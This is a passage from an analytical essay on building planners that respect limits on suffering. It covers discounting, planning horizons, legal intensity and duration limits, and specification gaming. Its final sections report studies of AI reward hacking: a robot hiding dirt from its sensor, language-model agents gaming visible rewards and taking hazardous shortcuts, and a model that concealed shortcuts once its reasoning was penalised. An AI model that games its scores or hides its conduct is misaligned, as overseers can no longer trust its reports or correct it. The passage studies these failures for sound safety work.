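| −3 throughout | 15 | 3 |

A discounted budget of 2 permits only the life that ends in permanent agony, while a cap of 2 on the long-run average permits only the life that begins with ten periods of agony. A momentary floor at −4 forbids both of those lives and permits the life at −3.

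Raising γ towards 1 brings a policy's discounted total, multiplied by 1 − γ, closer to its long-run average. But Agnihotri and colleagues report that using a large discount factor in existing algorithms doesn't work well for limits on long-run averages. The performance bounds behind those algorithms also become useless as γ approaches 1. Their algorithm works with averages directly and did better in simulated robot tasks.

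### Planning only a few periods ahead

A planner can also ignore later suffering because its plan ends too soon. Suppose a mild treatment in period 2 would prevent the agony in period 9. In period 2, a planner that looks five periods ahead considers only periods 3 to 7, so it has no reason to treat. It first considers period 9 when it reaches period 4, and by then the treatment may no longer work.

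*Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which the best of three actions depends on the horizon. Over five steps, the actions yield total rewards of 6, 0 and 0, so a planner with that horizon chooses the first. Over an infinite horizon with γ = 0.9, they are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, which favours the second. The third has the highest long-run average reward. The finite-horizon planner also switches to the second action if its horizon is extended from five steps to 1,000.

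Looking further ahead takes more computation. The usual alternative is a terminal constraint, which requires a short plan to end in a state from which the planner can keep the floor. For a momentary floor, these are the states in K, the set that the backward algorithm finds. If a plan ends in K, the planner can take its first step and then add a step at the end that stays in K, so it always has a permitted plan, however short its horizon. When outcomes are uncertain, every possible outcome of the plan has to end in K.

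A budget needs a terminal constraint on the remaining budget as well as on the patient's condition. With an undiscounted budget of 10, a planner that looks only one period ahead would wait rather than operate on the patient with the chronic disease, because waiting causes less suffering in that period. A terminal constraint would rule out waiting because it leads to a dead end.

A planner with a terminal constraint still needs a set of acceptable final states, so some of the long-range analysis has to be done beforehand. A designer who can't calculate the full set can use a smaller one, such as states in which patients have recovered and have some budget left, but the planner will then reject some safe plans.

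### When the planner reconsiders

Even a plan that covers the whole life may look wrong halfway through. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) defines time inconsistency as preferring a policy now but no longer preferring it when the same problem comes up later.

A planner can reverse its own plan if it doesn't discount by a fixed factor per period. Suppose it divides suffering t periods ahead by 1 + t, a form of hyperbolic discounting. A patient can have a treatment that causes 4 units of suffering in period 3, or wait until period 4, when it will cause 6. In period 0, these count as 4/4 = 1 and 6/5 = 1.2, so the planner chooses period 3. In period 3, they count as 4 and 6/2 = 3, so it postpones the treatment. With a fixed factor of γ = 0.8 per period, the earlier treatment is better at both dates.

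*Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes the economist Robert Strotz's response to time inconsistency, in which the planner predicts its future preferences and chooses the best current action given them. But such a consistent plan may exist only if the planner sometimes chooses at random. Chance would then partly determine when a patient suffers, which is a questionable way to make that decision.

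Exponential discounting avoids this reversal, but a limit on expected suffering can cause another. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover choosing between two tunnels. Tunnel A is more rewarding but has a 50 per cent chance of being rocky, and rocks cause 10 units of damage. Expected damage must not exceed 5. The rover's sensor is right 80 per cent of the time, so the expected damage in tunnel A is 8 after a "rocky" reading and 2 after a "clear" one.

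A plan to use tunnel A whatever the sensor reads has an expected damage of exactly 5, so it is permitted. Under this plan, the rover enters tunnel A even after a "rocky" reading, although tunnel B would keep the expected damage within the limit. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". If the rover replanned after the reading, it would choose tunnel B. In a simplified version of the problem, though, heading for tunnel A and then changing course earns less than choosing tunnel B from the start.

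A medical planner could do the same, giving a treatment even after a test shows it will probably cause agony. The low expected suffering of patients with better results would offset this. Ho and colleagues address the problem by applying the limit at every point in the plan. A patient's suffering so far plus her expected future suffering must stay within the original limit, and the remaining allowance grows by a factor of 1/γ each period, as the suffering budget does. A patient can still suffer more than the limit, but only because the planner is uncertain about her condition.

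Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, examine a case from Haviv in which a limit on an average becomes too strict partway through. The expected share of time in bad states may not exceed 12.5 per cent. Half the time, the process enters a branch where it spends 20 per cent of its time in bad states whatever the planner does. In the other branch, the planner can choose an option that earns more but spends 10 per cent of its time in bad states. Choosing that option would make the expected share 15 per cent at the start, so the original plan excludes it. Once the process has avoided the bad branch, the option would meet the limit, but the plan still excludes it because of a branch the process can no longer enter.

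The limit can also become far too loose. In another of their examples, a plan must limit the expected share of time that someone spends broke. If the chance of winning a lottery is below 1/11, the best plan is to squander the winnings, because a win is so unlikely that what happens afterward hardly affects the average. A cap on expected suffering would do little to protect a patient with a rare disease for the same reason.

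Haviv proposed applying the limit to every path, but no policy can meet it in his own example because the bad branch is unavoidable. Chong and colleagues conclude that a constraint should cover only what the decision maker controls. For a suffering floor, this would mean judging the planner by the suffering its choices cause or fail to prevent, so it would not be blamed for an incurable disease.

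### Starting afresh or carrying the past forward

A planner that reconsiders must also track how much budget is left. The next table shows the late agony path with a discounted budget of 2 and γ = 0.8. A fresh budget resets to 2 at each assessment, while a carried-over budget grows by the rule above.

| Start of period | Discounted suffering still to come | Fresh budget | Carried-over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
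| 0 | 1.07 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 2 | 3.91 |
| 6 | 4.10 | 2 | 7.63 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 | 14.90 |

With a fresh budget, the planner accepts the agony at first but rejects it from period 3 onwards. This helps the patient if the planner can still prevent the agony; otherwise, the planner has no permitted option. With a carried-over budget, the planner accepts the agony throughout, but its decision gives the patient's pain in period 9 barely an eighth of its full weight.

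Without discounting, carrying the budget forward is clearly better than resetting it each period. If a budget of 10 resets each period, the planner can put someone at −8 now while planning no further suffering, then do the same in each later period. After ten periods the person has suffered 80 units, even though every plan was within the budget.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, finds a similar pattern when a planner combines aims with different discount factors. An agent earns 0.5 for each day of play, with γ = 0.5, and 0.3 for each day of work, with γ = 0.9. Adding the two values gives these totals:

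| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But the agent faces the same choice each day and keeps playing, so it ends up with the worst of the four plans. A planner that discounts benefits to other people more steeply than a patient's suffering could likewise put off relieving her day after day.

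Designers have a practical reason to use one discount factor for everything. Wachi and colleagues allow separate factors for reward and cost, but when the two are equal, an algorithm can add the weighted cost to the reward and solve an ordinary problem with a single reward. Pitis proves that when the factors can differ, no rule that ignores history can simultaneously satisfy standard axioms of rational choice, keep its preferences consistent over time, and rank two options equally whenever they are equal on every individual aim.

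His solution shrinks each aim's weight by its own discount factor as time passes, which takes one extra number per aim. After a day of play, the weight on play falls to 0.5 and the weight on work to 0.9, so the agent works. This makes the plan consistent, but it also puts the first day's preferences above all later ones. Pitis objects that preferences change and that people shouldn't have to carry out their ancestors' preferences.

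He considers resetting the weights every N steps, which in the example makes the agent play once every N days, but he prefers to let old weights fade gradually. In a version where the agent slowly comes to value occasional play, keeping 98 per cent of the old weights at each step gives a first-day value of 3.198 out of a possible 3.200, compared with 2.635 when none are kept.

This gives a planner reason to put less weight on older preferences, but it doesn't show that past suffering should also count for less. A patient's past suffering remains a fact about her life even if her preferences change.

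### Letting past suffering fade

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, do discount the past, in order to limit how much a planner has to remember. They study the fair sharing of resources. Each person's record Z_t combines the latest benefit u_t with a reduced version of the old record:

Z_t = γ_p Z_{t−1} + u_t.

If no benefit exceeds u_max, the record cannot exceed u_max/(1 − γ_p), however long the process runs. With perfect memory (γ_p = 1), it can grow without limit. At γ_p = 0.8, a past benefit loses half its weight in 3.11 steps, and the record behaves roughly like a sum of the last five benefits. At γ_p = 0.99, the half-life is 69 steps.

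They tested this with ten simulated agents, two of which gained more than the others from each resource. A learning algorithm shared out two resources at each step. With perfect memory it kept the distribution fairly equal in runs of up to 500 steps, but in runs of 10,000 steps it did no better than an algorithm with no memory. With a fading memory, it still learned to share fairly in the longest runs. A γ_p of 0.9 was enough when the algorithm maximised the product of everyone's benefits, but helping the worst-off agent required 0.99.

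There is less reason to forget past suffering under a suffering budget, because a planner can track a budget in whole units with limited memory. The total can grow without limit only if the planner keeps counting after the budget runs out or lets good periods refill it.

Fading would, however, let an exhausted budget recover. If past suffering fades by a factor of γ_p = 0.8 each period, about half of an exhausted budget of 10 is available again after three periods without pain. The planner would also have less need to ask patients about events long ago.

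The drawback is that severe suffering can recur indefinitely. With the same budget and rate, a planner could put someone at −8 every eighth period, or keep them at −2 in every period, for as long as they live. The floor then limits only recent suffering, much like a sliding window with a gradual cutoff, and no longer protects the life as a whole.

Discounting the past also reverses the effect of discounting the future. If we judge both lives at their end with γ_p = 0.8, early operation counts as 1.07 and late agony as 8, although the two lives contain the same suffering. Which life looks almost harmless depends only on the date at which we judge them.

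### Whether later suffering should count for less

Some reasons for discounting have nothing to do with how bad suffering is. One is that an endless sum may be infinite, and discounting makes it finite. This reason doesn't apply to a human life, which ends and so has a finite total of suffering anyway. Another is that money can earn interest, so a health service may be able to buy more relief later with what it saves today. That is a reason to compare budgets in different years carefully, but it doesn't make pain at age 70 any less bad.

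Uncertainty is a better reason to discount future harm, since the person may die first or someone may discover a cure. But a planner can represent both possibilities directly, with probabilities that depend on the disease and can change with new evidence. A fixed γ instead reduces the weight of every distant harm, including those that are almost certain to happen.

Many people also prefer to put pain off, and a competent patient may be entitled to do so with her own. But others would rather get an unavoidable operation over with than spend years dreading it. Respect for individual choice therefore can't justify a discount factor that the designer chooses for everybody, including infants and animals, who haven't expressed any view about the distant future.

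The strongest argument for discounting suffering itself comes from Parfit's account of personal identity. On this account, a woman of 30 may have less reason to care about her pain at 70 if her psychological connections to her older self are weak. The discount should then follow the strength of those connections, which need not fall by the same percentage every month. But the argument doesn't justify a planner in caring less about her later pain. The more the older woman resembles a separate person, the more her suffering for her younger self's benefit looks like one person suffering for another, which a floor is supposed to prevent.

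Henry Sidgwick, by contrast, argued in the nineteenth century that a mere difference in date gives no reason to care less about one part of a life than another. McKerlie's view that greater pain in the future can take priority over lesser pain today is consistent with this. A planner that discounts at γ = 0.99 a month would rather give a 30-year-old 124 units of suffering at 70 than one unit now, a choice that is hard to justify to her at 70.

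This neutrality is harder to defend for past suffering. Parfit imagines waking in hospital, unsure whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. Most people would hope it was yesterday, even though that means more pain over their whole life. If this preference is reasonable, suffering matters differently once it is over, and a planner should give more attention to the suffering it can still prevent. But a patient's relief that her surgery is over doesn't cancel the claim that her past suffering gives her. She may reasonably be glad it has ended and still think that someone else should be the next to suffer.

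## Rules that combine intensity limits with duration limits

Courts and lawmakers already limit how badly people may treat others and for how long. Their rules show what happens when officials apply a floor to real cases.

### An absolute ban with a flexible threshold

Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids torture and inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment. The ban is absolute, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a summary of case law by the Court's staff. A state can't suspend the ban even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, and the ban protects people whatever they have done. It also applies to punishments that are effective at deterring crime. The Court bases the absolute ban on respect for human dignity. Because no gain to other people can justify a breach,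 Article 3 has the structure of a suffering floor.

However, the ban applies only to treatment that reaches a minimum level of severity. Judges assess this case by case, considering how long the treatment lasted, its physical and mental effects and, in some cases, the victim's sex, age and health. They may also consider the treatment's purpose and context. A short duration can be a reason to find that treatment fell below the minimum, but it can't excuse treatment that reached it. The Court has called treatment inhuman partly because it went on "for hours at a stretch", and has found that keeping a man in handcuffs for a bus journey of about 20 hours was degrading.

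Some treatment breaches Article 3 however short it is. Police and prison officers breach it by any conduct that diminishes the dignity of a person they are dealing with. In the leading case, *Bouyid v Belgium*, which Mavronicola discusses, police officers slapped two people in custody, one of them a minor, once each. The Court found a violation.

This flexible threshold suits a court, which judges an episode after it has ended. A planner has to decide beforehand, when the length of the treatment may be unknown, so its designer needs a more precise threshold.

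### Three square metres

Prison overcrowding led the Court to a more precise test. In *Muršić v. Croatia* (2016), it confirmed that each prisoner in a shared cell should have at least 3 square metres of floor space. Below that, the Court strongly presumes a violation. The government can normally rebut the presumption only if the reductions in space were "short, occasional and minor", the prisoner had enough freedom of movement and activities outside the cell, and the prison was otherwise adequate. The government has to prove all three because it holds the records.

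Kristijan Muršić had less than 3 square metres for a total of 50 days, 27 of them consecutive. The Court found a violation for the 27 days. According to a Polish Ministry of Justice summary of the case, the Court accepted that the reductions in the other periods were short and minor and that conditions were generally appropriate.

The next table compares these periods with two earlier cases that the Court cited. The total shortfall is the missing floor space multiplied by the number of days.

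| Case | Space per prisoner (m²) | Days | Total shortfall (m² × days) | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muršić, longest period | 2.62 | 27 in a row | 10.3 | yes |
| Muršić, seven shorter periods | 2.55 to 2.62 | 23, at most 8 in a row | 9.5 | no |
| Fetisov | about 2 | 19 | 19 | no |
| Belyayev | 2.65 to 2.97 | 38, at most 26 in a row | 2.0 | no |

The number of consecutive days fits these results better than the total shortfall, which was almost the same for Muršić's shorter periods as for his longest one, and nearly twice as large in Fetisov. A rule based on consecutive days would still need to allow for tiny reductions, since Belyayev was short by only 0.03 square metres during his 26 days. The Court also considered other conditions, so four results can't establish a formula.

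In *Case of Muršić v. Croatia*, judges Sajó, López Guerra and Wojtyczek (2016) would also have found a violation in the shorter periods and in periods when Muršić had between 3 and 4 square metres.

The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture, which inspects prisons, uses a higher standard of 4 square metres. The Court declined to adopt it, partly because the committee tries to prevent ill-treatment while the Court decides whether ill-treatment has occurred. A planner's task is closer to the committee's, so its designer should aim for conditions some way above the level that would count as a breach.

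### Fifteen days

The United Nations adopted the Nelson Mandela Rules, its minimum standards for the treatment of prisoners, in 2015. The Rules define solitary confinement as confinement for at least 22 hours a day without meaningful human contact. They prohibit solitary confinement that is indefinite or lasts more than 15 consecutive days, in all circumstances.

The Rules treat the ban as part of the wider prohibition on torture and other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, but the provisions on solitary confinement don't explain why the limit is 15 days. The Association for the Prevention of Torture (2024) warns that isolation can do extreme damage to mental and physical health, and that it raises the risk of deliberate abuse because other prisoners, staff and relatives can't see what happens.

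A limit on consecutive days doesn't limit the total. A prison could isolate someone for 15 days, return them to ordinary conditions for one day and repeat the cycle, keeping them in solitary confinement for 343 days of a year without ever exceeding 15 in a row. An additional limit of 15 days in any 60 would reduce the maximum to 95 days a year. Someone confined alone for 21 hours and 50 minutes a day falls below the daily threshold, so they aren't in solitary confinement under the definition, even if this continues for years.

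Other parts of the Rules make such abuses harder. Solitary confinement has to be exceptional, and prisons may turn to it only when nothing else will work. They must end it as soon as they can and let someone independent review the decision. They should not use it for prisoners with disabilities that it would make worse. Health staff must visit isolated prisoners daily, report any harm and recommend changes where necessary. These safeguards could stop repeated 15-day spells, but they depend on people's judgment. A planner that checked only the number of consecutive days would lack these safeguards and could allow repeated spells.

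### Severity and duration in animal research

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) governs the use of animals in research. It classifies each procedure as mild, moderate or severe, or as "non-recovery" if the animal is under general anaesthesia throughout and never wakes up. Both intensity and duration affect the class.

| Expected pain, suffering or distress | Short-term | Long-lasting |
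|---|---|---|
| Mild | mild | moderate |
| Moderate | moderate | severe |
| Severe | severe | severe, and prohibited if nobody can relieve it |

The classification depends on the worst effects an individual animal is likely to experience, so one animal's agony counts even if the average across many animals is low.

Recital 23 bases the prohibition on an ethical need for an upper limit on what animals endure for science. But the limit applies only if the suffering is severe, is likely to be long-lasting and "cannot be ameliorated". It does not cover brief agony, or moderate pain however long it lasts. Researchers must still use anaesthesia or pain relief where appropriate, and an ethical review must weigh the harm against the expected benefit.

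As an exception, a government may provisionally allow a prohibited procedure for "exceptional and scientifically justifiable reasons". It must immediately inform the European Commission and the other member states and give its evidence. The Commission then has 30 days to put the matter before a committee, after which it either authorises the measure for a fixed time or requires the government to revoke it.

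The philosopher Tom Beauchamp and the veterinary scientist David Morton conclude that the Directive sets no absolutely binding limit on pain, and they criticise it for not analysing intensity and duration carefully enough. *Brexit*, a 2021 paper on British animal research after the country left the EU, agrees that the limit isn't absolute but reports that no government had used the exception since the Directive took effect in 2013. Governments may respect the limit, or they may rarely need to ask for an exception because the limit's terms are vague.

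### Counting what an animal has already endured

Reusing an animal can spare another from research, but it concentrates suffering on one individual. When an unused animal could be used instead, the European Union permits reuse only if the earlier procedures were mild or moderate, the animal has fully recovered, and the new procedure is not severe. A vet must also advise on the reuse, taking the animal's lifetime experience into account. In exceptional circumstances, the authorities may allow reuse after a severe procedure, provided the animal has undergone only one.

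These rules use the actual severity of earlier procedures, not the severity researchers predicted, just as a suffering budget shrinks by the amount of suffering that occurs.

The law gives no formula for measuring lifetime experience. In *Developing Recommendations for Cumulative Endpoints and Lifetime Use for Research Animals* (2021), Nunamaker, Davis and colleagues found no specific regulatory guidance in the US, Canada, the UK or the EU on when an animal has been through too much. In their 2017 survey of 154 laboratory animal professionals, only 36 per cent said their institution's policies covered lifetime use or cumulative experience. Most respondents supported guidelines for each species, but many worried that fixed policies would prevent them from judging individual cases.

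The survey also asked about a study that needed more than 100 blood samples from each animal. Of the respondents, 56 per cent preferred using more animals and taking fewer samples from each, 9 per cent preferred fewer animals with more samples, and most of the rest said it would depend on the details. Many professionals would therefore accept harm to more animals to limit the burden on each, as a lifetime budget does.

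Nunamaker and colleagues give two hypothetical examples of limits an institution could set. In the first, staff score each research dog's welfare at least twice a year, from 0 for the best to 10 for the worst, and retire the dog when its scores add up to 80. But the total depends on how often staff score the dog. A dog that always scores 4 would retire after ten years if assessed twice a year, but after five years if assessed four times a year. Multiplying each score by the time since the last assessment would solve this.

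The other example concerns horses that veterinary students practise on. Each week, a horse may undergo at most ten mild procedures, three moderate ones and one with a marked effect on welfare, such as passing a tube through the nose into the stomach. It has a week's rest for every four weeks of teaching, and retires after at most four years. It could still undergo the tube procedure about 166 times in those four years, so a cap on years of service limits total suffering only loosely.

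Companies often limit how many studies an animal can be used in and require rest between them. Kendrick, Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Animal reuse in safety assessment studies*, list typical limits, such as ten studies over two years for a rabbit, with at least two weeks' recovery after each. The length of the recovery period doesn't depend on welfare alone, because earlier drugs also need time to leave the body. A vet has to judge separately whether an animal's lifetime burden has become too great.

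Counting the studies an animal has been in can miss the main source of its distress, because every study counts the same. Kendrick and colleagues describe a macaque whose weight changed little during its first three studies. Before the fourth, its surroundings changed and its social group broke down, and it lost weight and took some time to regain it.

Reviewers also often receive poor information. *Approved Ambiguities*, a 2025 analysis of 44 Swedish research applications, found that only three researchers described both the duration of the harm and its intensity or frequency when weighing the ethics of their own project. Repetition makes harm harder to assess, because an animal may get used to a procedure or become more sensitive to it. Institutions also sometimes classify the same procedure differently. *Severity Classification of Laboratory Animal Procedures in Two Belgian Academic Institutions*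 (De Vleeschauwer, Lambaerts and colleagues, 2023) describes how two institutions worked together to align their classifications.

Planners for human patients would face some of the same problems. A precise budget for severe suffering is of little use if the people recording the suffering disagree about what counts as severe.

### A five-year average with a yearly cap

Limits on workers' exposure to radiation are an unusually clear example of a rule that combines a cap with a time window, though they don't concern suffering. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations shape most national laws, recommends that a worker's dose average no more than 20 millisieverts a year over five years and never exceed 50 in a single year. A millisievert measures a dose by the harm it may do to health. A worker may therefore receive at most 100 millisieverts over five years,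 and up to half of that in one year.

The averaging reflects the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to the total dose. On that assumption, one year at 50 millisieverts followed by four at 12.5 carries the same risk as five years at 20, so the rule can allow an unusually high dose in one year. The limits don't count doses from the worker's own medical care, and informed volunteers may exceed them to save lives in an emergency.

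The Commission's fixed five-year periods have the same weakness as calendar months, since a worker could receive 200 millisieverts in four consecutive years spanning two periods. The European Union's 2013 radiation directive prevents this by applying the average limit to any five consecutive years.

There is no separate lifetime limit for radiation, but someone who received 20 millisieverts every year from age 18 to 65 would accumulate 940 millisieverts. A window limit therefore implies a lifetime limit if the number of years is known. This calculation is easier to defend for radiation than for suffering, because people disagree about whether several mild pains can equal one severe pain.

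### One combined rule

A suffering rule can use the same proportions as the radiation limits, with a lifetime budget added:

w_t ≥ −4 for every t,

c_t + c_{t+1} + c_{t+2} + c_{t+3} + c_{t+4} ≤ 8 for any five consecutive periods,

c_0 + c_1 + … + c_T ≤ 10.

Each period can contain at most 4 units of suffering, half of what the window allows. The planner has to track the suffering in the last four periods and the remaining budget.

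| Path | Momentary floor | Window limit | Lifetime budget | What decides the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | passes | passes, at 0 | passes, at 0 | passes every part |
| Early operation | fails in the first period | passes, at 8 | passes, at 8 | the floor |
| Chronic | passes | fails in the third period, at 9 | fails in the fourth period, at 12 | the window |
| Late agony | fails in the tenth period | passes, at 8 | passes, at 8 | the floor |

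The budget doesn't change any of these verdicts, but it does exclude some lives that the floor and the window allow. A life at −1.5 throughout never breaches the floor and accumulates at most 7.5 units of suffering in any five periods, but its total exceeds the budget of 10 in the seventh period. Without the budget, the window would permit up to 16 units over ten periods and 128 over eighty. A budget of 10 would be very strict for a life of eighty periods, so the designer has to set the budget according to the length of life.

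The rule forbids both the early operation and the chronic option, so a patient with no other options still needs an exception. Under the procedure the Directive suggests, the planner would have to present its reasons to an outside body, which could approve a single period as low as −8 if this reduced the patient's own total suffering. A 30-day wait would be too long for most patients, so a hospital would need a faster panel.

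The exception would lift only the floor. An early operation would still have to meet the window limit and the budget, and it meets both, with a total of 8 for each. A second operation would raise the patient's total to 16, which is over the budget, so the planner couldn't use the exception repeatedly.

The legal rules also show that officials can apply exact limits on countable things, such as hours, days and square metres, more easily than terms such as "severe" and "long-lasting". A designer who wants outsiders to check the floor therefore has a reason to use countable limits, and to have independent people look for suffering that the counts miss.

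But a workable rule can still be wrong. The Directive allows researchers to cause an animal brief severe pain for the benefit of others, which is the kind of exchange a suffering floor is supposed to forbid. If the animal has a claim like a person's, years of consistent enforcement don't justify that permission. Similarly, prisons can easily apply the 15-day limit on isolation in the Mandela Rules, but whether the fifteenth day is acceptable depends on what it does to the prisoner.

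## How an optimiser can meet a floor and still fail the person

An optimiser is a planner that searches for the permitted option with the highest score. If some option meets the wording of a floor but defeats its purpose, the search may well find it. Researchers call this specification gaming. Limits based on averages, calendar months or short horizons are easy to game, because a planner can concentrate the suffering in one person, split it between two months or postpone it until after the plan ends. The two floors and the budget also have weak points.

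The lives below use the same limits as before: a momentary floor at −4, a lifetime floor at 0 and a budget of 10.

| Life | Lowest period | Total welfare | Total suffering | Momentary floor | Lifetime floor | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held at the floor: −4 for ten periods | −4 | −40 | 40 | passes | fails | fails |
| Bought agony: +6 for nine periods, then −54 | −54 | 0 | 54 | fails | passes | fails |
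| Spent budget: −10 once, then 0 for nine periods | −10 | −10 | 10 | fails | fails | passes |
| Blank: 0 for ten periods | 0 | 0 | 0 | passes | passes | passes |
| Early death: +2 for four periods, then death | +2 | 8 | 0 | passes | passes | passes |

### Living at the limit

Suppose each unit of suffering that a worker bears brings other people 2 units of benefit. A planner with a momentary floor will lower her welfare to the floor of −4 and keep it there for life, which is worse for her than the chronic path. The same thing happens whenever harming someone benefits others more than it harms her. Adding a suffering budget of 10 would stop this after two and a half periods, but would leave no permitted option for a patient who must choose between the early operation and the chronic path.

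A lifetime floor has the opposite weakness, because early happiness can offset later agony. Suppose the planner can make someone 1 unit happier early in life by making others 0.5 units worse off, and each unit she suffers in her last period makes others 2 units better off. Doing both leaves her lifetime total unchanged and others 1.5 units better off. The planner therefore has a reason to make her happy early so that it can hurt her later.

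One repair is to apply the floor to the rest of her life at every date:

w_t + w_{t+1} + … + w_T ≥ 0 for every t.

Early operation passes, because the remaining total is 46 at the start and stays positive. Late agony fails, because the remaining total is −8 at the start of the last period. Happiness can therefore compensate for suffering that came before it, but not for suffering that comes after. One drawback is that the planner has to forecast the rest of every life. Another is that even a last period at −1 breaks the rule, so most people who die of an illness would need an exception.

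A suffering budget gives the planner no incentive to reduce suffering that is already below the cap. Many constrained systems leave suffering out of the reward, so a planner will choose a plan with a reward of 100.1 and 10 units of suffering over one with a reward of 100 and no suffering, if both are within the budget. Subtracting suffering from the reward while keeping the cap fixes this example, because the first plan then scores 90.1. The designer still has to choose a weight for suffering, but the cap limits the harm if that weight is too low.

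The first three lives in the table each fail two of the tests, so applying the tests together rules them out. The blank life passes every test, but a planner could produce it by sedating someone for life, which prevents everything good as well as suffering. Raising the lifetime floor to 20 would rule out the blank life, but would leave the planner with no permitted option for people who can't reach 20.

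### Ending a life to keep a floor

Suppose a patient will have four periods at +2, one at −8 that no treatment can prevent, and then five at +6, for a total of 30. A strict momentary floor forbids every plan in which she lives to the fifth period. If she dies painlessly after the fourth, her total is only 8, but her life passes all three tests. The floor therefore permits the planner to let her die, or even to kill her, but not to keep her alive. A planner designing roads under the same floor would prefer crashes that kill instantly to crashes that leave people in severe pain.

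Poverty statistics have the same problem. *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement* (Kanbur and Mukherjee, 2007) points out that a poor person's death reduces poverty on all the commonly used measures. If four people in ten are poor and one of the four dies, the poverty rate falls from 40 to 33 per cent. A Tinbergen Institute abstract for a talk by Guilhem Cassan attributes this flaw to an implicit assumption that death is preferable to poverty. It proposes a measure that instead assumes someone who has died prematurely is no better off than a poor person.

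Another solution is to give people who die early a fictitious income for the missing years. *Premature mortality and poverty measurement in an OLG economy* explains that this requires deciding whether to do so for everyone who dies early or only for the poor. The income could match what the person had when alive, or be lower because dying early is itself a serious deprivation.

A planner could extend welfare paths in the same way. If it records each missing period as −5, the patient's early death breaches the floor at −4. But no single number works for everyone. At −5, the planner would still score a person facing years at −8 as better off dead, and it would have a reason to prolong the life of a person at −4.5 even if she had refused treatment. Because everyone dies eventually, the designer also has to decide how long each life should have been.

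It seems better to give death its own constraint. The planner could be required to keep each patient's risk of death no higher than under the safest available care, unless she consents to more. This also has a drawback. Suppose a drug would raise a patient from −8 to −2 but increase her risk of dying this month by 1 percentage point. The constraint forbids the drug if she is too ill to consent. Allowing an extra percentage point of risk every month would permit the drug, but over five years that compounds to about a 45 per cent chance of death.

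### Keeping the reward after a breach

Some learning systems end a run as soon as the agent exceeds its budget. McMahan and Zhu point out that the agent keeps the reward it has already earned, so it still has an incentive to act unsafely.

Suppose safe care earns 1 unit of reward in each of ten periods. A reckless treatment earns 4 units in each of the first three periods and exceeds the patient's budget in the fourth, which ends the run. The reckless treatment earns 12 in total and safe care earns 10, so the agent learns to choose the reckless treatment. The record also stops at the breach, although the patient goes on suffering.

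Cancelling the reward after a breach helps only when a breach is likely. If the reckless treatment had an 80 per cent chance of lasting all ten periods, its expected reward would still be 32. McMahan and Zhu's anytime constraint rules out the gamble but makes planning much harder. The run should also continue after a breach, so the planner still has a reason to relieve the patient.

### Measured and actual suffering

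A planner acts on measured suffering, such as a pain score, and some actions change the score without changing the pain. Suppose a patient's welfare is −6. Better care would raise it to −4 but lower other people's welfare by 10 units. Discouraging her from complaining would lower their welfare by only 1 unit and raise her measured welfare to −4, but her actual welfare would stay at −6. A planner that checks the floor against the measurement will discourage her. Unlike random error, this error grows as the planner gets better at finding actions that change only the score.

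*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) demonstrates the problem with a simulated robot and four patches of dirt. The robot can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and the sensor that scores it can't distinguish between the two. After training on the sensor's score alone, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 without taking any dirt to the bin.

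Osei then penalised the robot for covering dirt and for still holding undelivered dirt at the end of a run, and trained it partly on examples of honest cleaning. The robot stopped using the rug, but it delivered only two of the four patches. In this small world, every gain on the sensor is either real cleaning or an event that the penalty counts:

sensor gain = real cleaning + penalised events.

If the designer caps the penalised events at K, real cleaning must be at least the sensor gain minus K in every run. Similarly, if a patient's pain score improves by 20 points and at most 3 can come from concealment, at least 17 points are real relief. Osei proves this guarantee but did not train a robot under the cap. The proof also requires knowing every way to fool the sensor. That is easy in a grid Osei designed, but a hospital would have to detect pain that patients were hiding. Osei suggests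 enforcing the cap by ending the run or blocking further gaming. Blocking seems safer, given the incentive McMahan and Zhu describe.

Language models can behave in similar ways without any training on the task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four models on simple text-based grids that have both a visible reward and a hidden safety score. In a task about watering tomatoes, GPT-5-mini earned 13.26 on the visible reward but 3.41 on the hidden score. In another task, all four models took a hazardous shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present. Training smaller models directly on the visible reward widened the gap between the two scores.

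The prompts didn't explain the goal, which may have caused some of these failures. When Çağatan and Zhao told one model that it had to complete laps in a boat race, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, although another model reached 48 without being told. Good scores can also be misleading. One model seemed not to avoid being switched off, but it had misidentified the tile that interrupts it as something to collect.

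Newer models cheat less often, at least on ordinary tasks. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports tests by the security startup Gray Swan in which the cheating rate was 0.8 per cent across 25 scenarios for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and above 10 per cent for several other companies' models. Even at 0.8 per cent, a planner with one opportunity a day would cheat about three times a year. The tests show that agents exploit gaps between a score and its purpose, but they don't show how often a planner would hide suffering, because none of them measured harm to a person.

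### Penalising the evidence

Punishing signs of bad behaviour can hide the behaviour without stopping it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

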